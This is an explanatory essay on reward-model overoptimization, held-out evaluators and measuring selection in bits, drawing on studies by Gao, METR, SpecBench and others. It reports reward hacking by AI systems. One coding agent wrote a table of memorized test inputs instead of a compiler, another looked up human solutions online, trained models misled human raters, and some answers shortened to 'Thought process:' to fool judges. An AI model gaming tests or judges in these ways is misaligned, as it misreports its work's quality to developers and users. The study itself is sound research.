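The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how fast the benefit wears off. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/2β and the gain is gone at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β, so they allowed more selection before the gold score fell. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

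Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights step by step, needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against comparing methods by divergence. Plots of gold score against proxy score look much more alike for the two methods, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

Two normal scores with a positive correlation can't produce such a fall, so the fall in the tail must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

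The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look very different. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy's top choice among ten answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. On this scale, 0 is the starting model's average and 1 is one standard deviation above that average. The top choice among 100 answers, and also among 1,000, was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

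### How much selection can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one in 2026: the achievable gold gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence budget in nats. Their exact upper bound is

gold gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores. The bound applies to a simple model with a large set of responses, each with an independent, normally distributed gold score. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much comparisons made for some prompts help with others.

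The K term inside the minimum comes from a limit on how far any kind of selection can shift an average. A policy that initially does not select for gold scores and then moves K nats from its starting point can raise the average of a normally distributed score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Choosing the best of 8,192 candidates gives K = 8.0 and a limit of 4.0 standard deviations, though even a perfect proxy would reach only about 3.8.

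The M term comes from counting responses. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are possible answers to a new prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so its expected gold score stays at the average. At best, a method finds the best of about 2pM responses, however many candidates it draws. Aouad and colleagues come close to the upper bound by comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, which reveals the full order of that set. For large budgets, the resulting gain is at least the upper bound divided by √2. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the law, though it may take more data for the gain to appear.

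The law can also be stated in bits. With normal scores, a response z standard deviations above the mean has about z²/(2 ln 2) bits, plus a few more that grow very slowly. Substituting the upper bound for z limits the gold bits to roughly the smaller of K in bits and the data term, log₂(1 + 2pM), again plus a few. Each doubling of the candidates adds one proxy bit, which may bring up to about one more gold bit while K is the smaller term. Once the data term is smaller, adding candidates no longer raises the limit on gold bits. Doubling the comparisons raises that limit by at most about one bit, and the all-pairs construction gains about half a bit. The two terms balance when K is near log(pM). For best-of-n this means about 2.7pM candidates, so the number worth drawing grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

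#### The experiment

The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues split these into 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold gain at any number of candidates up to 8,192. They varied the number of comparisons, M, by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covers only two prompts. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding prompts as much as the effect of adding comparisons.

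Four candidate formulas, each with a free intercept and slope, were fitted to the peak gains of ten proxies. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies with noise-free labels and best-of-n selection, they explained the following shares of the variance (R²).

| Peak gold gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The fit of the √log M form ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method. Fits were slightly looser with the noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's true preference. The results leave little doubt that growth is slow, but they distinguish √log M from log M less clearly because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. With noise-free labels, the tests favored √log M for the two larger proxies. For the smallest proxy, the tests were inconclusive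 with noise-free labels, and log M fit very slightly better with noisy ones.

The fits don't show how many proxy bits became gold bits. They test how the peak depends on M, with the slope left free, so they support the shape of the law but not the rate of one bit per doubling. The gains are also averages in standard deviations, and the gold scores were not normally distributed. On four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, which tends to shorten the upper tail. For the most skewed prompt, a standard correction for skewness and kurtosis puts the 97.7th percentile at about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2 for a normal distribution. The same gain can therefore correspond to a higher rank than the normal table suggests.

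### How many bits would a perfect optimizer need?

Aouad and colleagues built on a model from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) that takes selection to its limit. A designer gives an agent a proxy reward over outcomes, and the agent learns its environment completely and picks whichever policy maximizes the expected proxy reward. The question is how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the result to be safe.

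Two baselines define safety. One is the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, such as a robot with random controls that falls over and lies there. The other is the value of perfectly optimizing a reward that has nothing to do with the true one. Marklund and colleagues consider worlds in which the second is far worse, because a capable agent would rearrange the world toward an arbitrary end. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold V† between the two. If true rewards are independent across outcomes, and independent of what the agent can bring about, then a proxy that keeps the agent above the threshold must satisfy

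information in the proxy ≥ (1 / a) · D(V† ‖ ε)

The number ε is close to the value of optimizing an unrelated reward, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips whose chances of success are V† and ε. The number a is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. When a is small, the proxy has to identify very many safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be unreachable.

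For small ε, the divergence D is roughly V† times the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome, which is the share of all outcomes that are safe, expressed in bits. With V† = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and a equal to one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. A yes-or-no comparison provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, 13 times the largest dataset in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues.

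Marklund and colleagues estimate much larger numbers for a coding agent, with terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. But a terabyte is their estimate of the space needed to store one complete record of the agent's future, while the bound depends only on how rare safe records are. The two figures match only if hardly any possible records are safe. Four million bits is half a megabyte, and a reward model may learn far more than that about human preferences from the text it first trains on.

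The other weak point is the assumption of independence across outcomes, which means that judging one outcome gives no information about the next. A second theorem lets the proxy generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and the bound still holds when the reachability of a group replaces that of a single outcome. Real reward models generalize more freely than this. All the gold gains that Aouad and colleagues measured were on prompts not used in training.

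A third result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, covers weak optimization. However few bits the designer supplies, some proxy with no more than that many bits beats the best uninformed policy when pursued with suitably limited pressure. This holds as long as the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out, and it agrees with the rise and fall of the gold score. Best-of-n selection has a protection that the perfect optimizer lacks, because it can only choose among responses the reference model wrote. With an unrelated score, it returns a random one of these, with an average percentile of 50.

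### A correlation that breaks under optimization

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in two steps. A score counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the behavior of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Maximizing the exact opposite of the true reward is therefore not reward hacking, because that score has no positive correlation with the true reward and so isn't a proxy. The coding answer that ranked 1st on the reward model and 350th on the hidden tests probably wouldn't count either, because it is still better than most drafts.

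In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic on a highway. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a policy trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The correlation no longer held for this behavior, which human drivers almost never show.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five of their test environments. In the language-model test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37 on the true reward, and training on the proxy without a penalty for drift lowered the score to 9.16. The score was 16.81 with the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty at its best setting, and 16.94 with a penalty on chi-squared divergence.

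The chi-squared penalty rests on Laidlaw's theorem about mild selection. With gains in standard deviations under the base policy, it guarantees

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

For best-of-n selection, the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so we can calculate the theorem's guarantee for each n. The table assumes r = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores.

| Candidates | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
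|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.45 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | −1.26 | 1.88 |

The guarantee is at its best with five or six candidates and runs out at 22.

Later cases involve rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model checks one by one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training against a weighted sum of these criteria. Coverage of the relevant points rose, but appropriateness on physicians' criteria kept out of training fell below that of the untrained model. Meeting easy criteria made up for missing a critical one. In medicine and dialogue, combining the same criteria differently was enough to shift the collapse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a related imbalance in 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, where most of the reward was for including something and little was for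 avoiding something. After training, responses met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%.

### Do reward models come apart on selected responses?

A gold model is usually larger than its proxy, so some of their disagreement reflects the proxy's smaller capacity. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed that difference by comparing reward models of the same size. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test comparisons of summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models were right 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

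The researchers then had one model choose the best of n summaries and the others score that choice. Each gain below is their published average for the 3-billion-parameter models minus the average for a single random summary.

| Candidates | Gain on the selecting model | Gain on models with different pretraining | Ratio | Same top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 78% |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.13 | 0.76 | 50% |
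| 64 | 2.21 | 1.68 | 0.76 | 26% |

The ratio of the two gains suggests a milder reading than that of Eisenstein and colleagues, who emphasize the widening gap between the gains and the different top choices. For jointly normal scores with equal spread, the ratio would equal the correlation at every n, and here it is nearly constant. A correlation of 0.76 also implies that two models agree on 77% of random pairs, close to the 78% in the first row. Up to 64 candidates, then, ordinary regression to the mean is enough to explain why a response picked by one model gains less under the other. For models with 220 million parameters, the ratio falls slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80. Models that share their pretraining and differ only in fine-tuning have a ratio of about 0.9 and make the same choice from 64 summaries 43% of the time.

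Results differed under reinforcement learning, which can make a new kind of response common, whereas best-of-64 only reorders responses that the reference model already writes. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt at intervals during training and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, most of all when the penalty for drift was weak and between models with different pretraining. On a dialogue task with one of the smallest reward models as the proxy, the average score from a larger evaluator fell from 1.43 to −0.35 as the researchers cut the penalty from 0.1 to 0.025. With a 3-billion-parameter proxy, it rose from 1.59 to 2.32 over the same range.

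Combining five reward models helped, especially when they differed in pretraining, but it didn't stop the failures they had in common. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and rejected responses in the human preference data. After training against a combined reward, about half of the trained model's responses were lists. All the reward models gave lists high scores, so their agreement didn't show that the responses were good.

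### From mean scores to ranks

Most of these studies report mean scores, not ranks. A mean gold gain of 1.5 standard deviations does not by itself fix a percentile. It does if gold scores are normal both over the reference distribution and among the selected responses. With a mean gain of Δ standard deviations and a spread of s among the selected responses,

average percentile = Φ( Δ / √(1 + s²) )

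A gain of 1.5 then puts the average percentile at 93 if all selected responses score alike, and at 86 if they vary as much as ordinary ones do. Without normality, the mean gold score can fall while the average percentile rises. Suppose that nine in ten selected responses lie at the 90th percentile of a normal reference distribution, and the tenth lies 12 standard deviations below the mean. The mean gold score is then slightly lower than before selection, so this is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, yet the average percentile is 81.

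A common statistic, the *win rate* against the reference model, is the share of cases in which the selected response beats a random reference response to the same prompt. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states formally that, without ties, this equals the average percentile of the selected responses. Eisenstein and colleagues report it for best-of-64 selection, with a larger reward model as the judge. The selected response's percentile on the selecting model averages 98.5 by construction. On the larger model, it averaged 85.3 when a single 3-billion-parameter model selected the response and 90.0 when a group of five with different pretraining did. In the dialogue task, with 32 candidates, the single model's choices averaged 77.9.

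Under the normal model, the 85.3 percentile figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59 between selector and judge. The typical choice then has 6.5 bits on the selecting model and about 3.5 on the judge, so roughly half the proxy bits become gold bits. The dialogue figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. These conversions assume that scores are normally distributed, but the percentiles don't depend on that assumption.

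Zhang and colleagues avoid the conversion by assuming that gold scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes each score its own percentile and the mean score equal to the win rate. They then treat the proxy as a rearrangement of the gold ranking and ask which mistakes lower the gold score most. As selection gets stronger, errors among the top responses matter most. A proxy that orders the best 10% correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate divergence, even if it misgrades the rest. If a proxy reverses the top 10% but ranks everything else correctly, strong selection ends up at the 90th gold percentile. The loss is only 10 percentile points, but it caps the result at 3.3 gold bits, however many proxy bits selection adds.

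A win rate measures how far into the tail of the reference distribution a model's responses fall only if the opponent is the reference model. Zhang and colleagues refined rubrics by having a model find what separates two excellent responses. On one set of general prompts, this raised the trained model's win rate from 31.3% to 39.7%. The opponent was a stronger model, and the untrained model beat it 5.2% of the time, so neither figure is a percentile among the untrained model's own responses.

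Published figures for rank agreement between reward models are easier to find. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how reward models and people rank the same things and ideas, from "Unconditional love" to "Sports bra". It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between reward models, τ averaged 0.55, so two models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, as with the summaries. Between models and people, it averaged 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compared a rubric-based reward model with ordinary ones on the same responses. For responses from one of three language models, the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45. For the other two, the rubric-based model agreed with the ordinary ones about as well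 as they agreed with one another.

Reward models and people agree less when the items compared are close in quality. In the token study, τ between models and people was 0.19 among the 100 highest-rated items and 0.08 among the 100 lowest. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) likewise found that reward models track human ratings less well among responses of similar quality. Some of this drop is expected, because correlation usually falls when the range of quality is narrow. The τ of 0.19 therefore doesn't show that reward models are especially unreliable about excellent responses, and the lower τ among the lowest-rated items suggests that they do worse at the bottom.

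## Can a held-out evaluator be trusted to give the right rank?

In experiments with a gold reward model, the gold ranking is right by definition because the researchers treat it as the truth. A developer checking a real system has no such ranking. Hidden tests, stronger models and human reviewers all measure quality imperfectly, so a held-out evaluator is a second proxy and can also rank an action wrongly.

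### What "held out" has to mean

A held-out evaluator must be kept out of training and out of the system's reach, and hiding a file may not be enough. In *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, a coding agent worked on issues from public software projects without seeing the tests. In several runs it found the human developers' own solution online, and METR discarded those runs.

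The developer must also avoid using the evaluator to choose among runs, because choosing is a kind of training. *hacktrace* (2026) reports one set of ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. The run with the best pass rate on visible tests (92%) passed all the tests on only 6.7% of problems. Eight of the other nine runs did better by that measure, and the best reached 45%. Choosing a run by its score on a hidden test set can likewise favor one that exploits flaws in that set.

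Finally, the evaluator must not share the training proxy's errors. Restricting access to the evaluator cannot guarantee this. If the training grader overrates long answers, a grader that nobody has used before may overrate them too.

### When both scores share an error

Suppose that true quality V is normally distributed with variance 1. The proxy and the evaluator both add the same error C, also with variance 1, and each adds a private error with variance 0.25:

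proxy = V + C + E₁

evaluator = V + C + E₂

Each score then has a variance of 2.25, and their covariance is 2. The scores correlate at 2/2.25 = 0.89 with each other, but only at 1/√2.25 = 0.67 with true quality. By the formula for normal scores, an action at the 99.9th percentile of the proxy has an average percentile of 99.4 on the evaluator and 95.1 on true quality. The evaluator therefore places the action in about the top 1 in 170, when its true quality is closer to the top 1 in 20.

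The action's proxy score is 4.64. Gao and colleagues show that when scores are normally distributed, a selected action's score divides between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. On average, 2.06 points of this score come from quality, 2.06 from error the proxy shares with the evaluator, and 0.52 from the proxy's private error. Scoring the action again with the evaluator removes only the private error.

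Compare an evaluator that is exactly as accurate but whose errors are unrelated to the proxy's:

| Evaluator | Correlation with proxy | Correlation with quality | Action's average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the common error | 0.89 | 0.67 | 99 |
| Same amount of error, all private | 0.44 | 0.67 | 85 |
| True quality itself | 0.67 | 1 | 95 |

The evaluator with unrelated errors gives a rank that is too low, but an auditor can correct for that by taking more readings. A shared error is more dangerous because it makes the two scores agree, which looks like confirmation. An auditor who sees a correlation of 0.89 between the scores and assumes their errors are independent will estimate each score's correlation with quality as √0.89 = 0.94, and expect the action to average the 99.7th percentile on quality. Adding more evaluators with the same shared error helps little. Averaging an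 unlimited number of them removes their individual errors but leaves V + C, quality plus the shared error, and an action at the 99.9th percentile of that average still averages only the 96th percentile on quality.

Reward models seem to share errors. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, but models and people agreed on only about 65%. If the human ranking were correct, the scores were normally distributed and the models' errors were independent, two models would agree on about 56% of pairs. Noise in the human ranking could explain some of the gap between 56% and 78%, but explaining all of it would take about three times as much noise as signal.

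### Software tests and the people who maintain the code

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of single features, but not the hidden tests, which combined those features. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organized its search for solutions. One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

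The researchers go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. Making features work together is harder than making each work alone, so honest mistakes could also produce a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which honest mistakes would also explain. A gap shows that the visible tests overrated the code, but finding out why requires reading the code.

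Hidden tests can overrate code as well. In its 2025 study, METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues and ran the human developers' tests on the results. The agent passed them in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 solutions by hand, including four that had passed every test, and found none that a project could accept as it stood. All four came with inadequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a human to write a solution from scratch.

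In a later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they rarely did. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them, which shows that human reviewers are noisy evaluators too. METR divided the merge rates by 0.68 to allow for this, and the adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test pass rates.

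The published margin understates the uncertainty in the adjustment because METR treated the 68% as exact. With 47 changes, the true baseline could be from about 55% to 81%, which still leaves a large gap of about 16 to 30 points.

Much of the difference in rank comes from ties. METR's figures imply that, averaged over the five models, about 58% of attempts passed the tests and about 23% would also have satisfied a maintainer. Among these attempts, passing the tests is worth 0.8 bits, and satisfying a maintainer as well is worth 2.1. Ties don't explain the whole difference, since maintainers rejected some passing changes for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code. METR also cautions that the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually do.

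### Judges that accept empty answers

Developers often use a language model as the judge where no tests exist. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a serious weakness in such judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The model in training had shortened its answers to phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking these answers correct even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

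The researchers then gave ten empty responses of this kind to several judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer in 73% of cases, Qwen2.5 72B in 67% and GPT-4o in 29%. Two stronger judges of the time, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4, accepted it in 3.4% and 0.5% of cases, though o1's rate was 10.8% on another set of questions.

A judge can have this flaw and still agree well with people on ordinary answers, because ordinary answers are almost never empty. The flaw matters only once optimization produces answers that exploit it. Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the same judge was not a reliable defense, since the runs share the judge's errors. Retraining worked better. The researchers took 20,000 model answers, kept only the opening sentence of each, labeled these openings as incorrect and added them to 160,000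 ordinary examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten responses, none of which had been in the added data, and the smaller of the two judges still agreed closely with human graders. This removes one known weakness, but a developer would have to find any others separately.

Two judges can also reward the same irrelevant feature. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions and deliberately added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer praised itself, so that they knew which flaw to look for. On a separate test of instruction following, the model scored 23.7, against 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares pairs of answers, it scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers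 suspect that the Arena-Hard judge has a similar bias. After medical training with the same bonus, however, scores fell on both the medical benchmark and Arena-Hard.

### Human raters

People can share a proxy's errors too, especially if the proxy learned from people. The best-known demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward meant to reflect human approval. On question answering, training raised human approval by 9.4 points with a general reward and 6.0 with a task-specific one. On programming, it raised approval by 14.3 points. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, but raters accepted more wrong answers than before, often with high confidence.

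Training on actual correctness produced a model that misled raters far less often when it was wrong, so the fault lay largely in the reward. A reward that imitates human approval also imitates people's blind spots, and a new group of raters will probably have the same ones. (None of this requires a model that deliberately seeks approval.)

In more recent work with experts, by contrast, METR's maintainers were stricter than the automated tests. The shared-error account predicts this, since METR had selected most of the changes for passing tests and none for impressing maintainers. The 2024 result therefore shows that human review is weakest when training has targeted human approval, not that it is useless.

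### A training grader against a panel of judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives the most detailed record of how two evaluators diverge during training. It describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with a rubric, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and the strong one on 92%.

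Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria on 300 test questions that the training grader had newly marked as met. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. These shares are probably underestimates, because a criterion was not counted as rejected if even one panel member accepted it.

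In the medical run with the weak grader, the training score kept rising, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. The model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, also rose at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but it had lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. (The paper gives the loss as a quarter, but its table shows 19%.) Wrongly credited criteria also became more common in larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each setup had only one training run, so the results don't show how much chance affects the outcome.

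The panel used the same rubrics as the training grader, so it shared any error in them. To test for this, the researchers took the medical run with the strong grader, where training had seemed to go well, and asked the three panel models to compare the final model's answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

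If we ignore ties, a win rate against the reference model is an average percentile, so the same judges place the same answers at about the 86th percentile on average with the rubric and about the 22nd without it. The trained model's answers had nearly tripled in length. Without the rubric, the judges rated them 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

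The judgment without a rubric isn't neutral either. The judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to mark a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. Those instructions penalize the kind of answer that the rubrics encouraged. They may well describe what a patient needs, but different instructions could have produced a different rank. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, overall quality fell much less, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

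The panel members also agreed with one another far more than with people. Each matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but against medical and science experts they scored only about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. The two figures come from different answers and different measures, and experts also disagree among themselves. Still, close agreement among three models from three companies is weak evidence that they are right. The weak and strong training graders also made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

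### What a held-out evaluator can still do

Held-out evaluators are still good at exposing errors that only the training proxy makes, and these errors can be large. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company grade its answers every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

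Yang and colleagues argue that the stronger judge needn't be accurate for this comparison to work. If it is always ten points too harsh, its whole curve shifts down without changing shape, so this bias can't make one score fall while the other rises. An error shared by both judges can't either, because exploiting it raises both scores. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could still explain this pattern if they change as the model's style changes. To check for this, they looked at the answers, which late in training had turned into repeated headings and placeholder lists with little content.

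When a held-out evaluator's score falls while the proxy's rises, something has usually gone wrong. When both rise, we can conclude only that errors unique to the proxy aren't driving the improvement, because an error the two share would also raise both scores.

Using evaluators with different weaknesses reduces this problem. In the worked example, an evaluator with independent errors put the action at the 85th percentile, when its true rank was the 95th. Averaging five such evaluators, whose errors are also independent of one another, puts it at the 92nd. How different the evaluators are matters more than how many there are. A set of hidden tests, a maintainer and a judge without a rubric are less likely to share a mistake than three language models with the same rubric. If different evaluators give similar ranks, the true rank is probably near them. If the ranks are far apart, like the 86th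 and 22nd percentiles above, the developer at least knows that the rank depends on how much weight length and accuracy are given.

### How repeated use wears an evaluator out

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a coding assistant, all of which would solve 60% of problems in the long run. The developer tests each on 300 hidden problems and keeps the one that scores highest. The standard error of each result is 2.8 points, and the best of 20 independent normal draws averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore appear to solve about 65%, although it is no better than the rest. On a new set of 300 problems, it would fall back to about 60%. (Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same problems, which makes the effect smaller in practice.)

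Using the evaluator repeatedly makes this worse, even if each use reveals very little. If a choice depends on K nats of information about the evaluator's errors, it can inflate the score by at most √(2K) standard errors, a limit that Aouad and colleagues trace to earlier work on selection bias in data analysis. Ten yes-or-no answers about whether a change helped can steer the developer to any one of 1,024 versions, so they can carry 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. That allows an inflation of up to 3.7 standard errors, or roughly 10 points in this example.

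New test problems remove this kind of luck but not a systematic flaw in the evaluator. If the hidden tests don't cover how a program handles invalid input, choosing versions by their hidden score will favor those that neglect it, and so will using new tests written the same way. By then the evaluator has become another training proxy, and the developer needs a different kind of evaluator to detect the flaw.

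*SpecBench* gives mixed evidence on how quickly selecting for visible test scores widens the gap between visible and hidden test results. One search method always kept the version with the best visible score. With OpenAI's Codex agent, this method produced the largest gap of the three methods tried, but with another agent, OpenCode, it produced a smaller gap than a method that explored many branches. Selection can preserve real improvements as well as flaws, and which of these dominates depends on what the agent produces.

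Developers can keep a held-out evaluator reliable for longer by consulting it less often. They often consult it to decide when to stop training, and the rubric study offers a substitute for this that needs no judge. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's peak. A developer could use the difference to choose when to stop and consult the panel only once, as a final check.

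Public benchmarks become less reliable over time even when each developer is careful, because many developers use them and their contents spread. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, reports that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier progress well. OpenAI's reasons were flaws in the benchmark's tests and contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions had entered training data.

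## Can a score always be found on which an action is extreme?

An observer who may use any score can always find one on which a given action is extreme. A score that gives 1 to the chosen action and 0 to everything else puts that action first. In the invented coding example, the answer that came 350th of 1,000 on the hidden tests gets 9.97 bits on such a score, and the worst draft in the batch would get the same on a score made for it. No score could give either of them more, because the tail always includes the action itself, which limits the action to −log₂ P_ref(x) bits.

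Yudkowsky raised the problem in *Measuring Optimization Power* with a coin example. Suppose that 30 flips produce a random-looking string of heads and tails. On a score that rewards only that string, the result has 30 bits, or about one chance in a billion. Some mind may have wanted exactly that string, and we cannot rule that out from the flips alone.

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* face the same difficulty. They look for a reward function that explains an agent's *policy*, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed in 2000 that a constant reward makes every policy optimal. All actions tie on that reward, so the tail measure gives each of them 0 bits. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, also define a reward that makes the policy's actions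 extreme by giving 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. For theories of agency, *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022) concludes that calling something an expected-utility maximizer predicts almost nothing unless we also limit how complex the utility function may be, because we can reverse-engineer one for so many systems.

### What a search costs

Suppose that an observer fixes m scores before seeing the action, then reports the one on which it ranks highest. On any one score, at most a share 2^−b of the reference distribution has b bits or more. (Take the lowest-scoring action that does. All the others score at least as well, so together they can't exceed its tail position.) Adding up the m shares limits the chance that a random action does this well somewhere on the list:

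P_ref( at least b bits on some score ) ≤ m · 2^−b

Searching over m scores therefore means subtracting log₂ m bits from the result. For 500 scores that is about 9 bits, which leaves only about 1 bit of a 10-bit result. Up to 49% of random actions could do as well on at least one of the 500 scores.

The outside observer in the coding example found that the submitted answer ranked 20th of 1,000 for small edits, which is 5.6 bits. If the observer tried 20 scores and picked the one with the most extreme result, only 1.3 bits are left after correcting for the number tried. If the observer tried 50, nothing is left.

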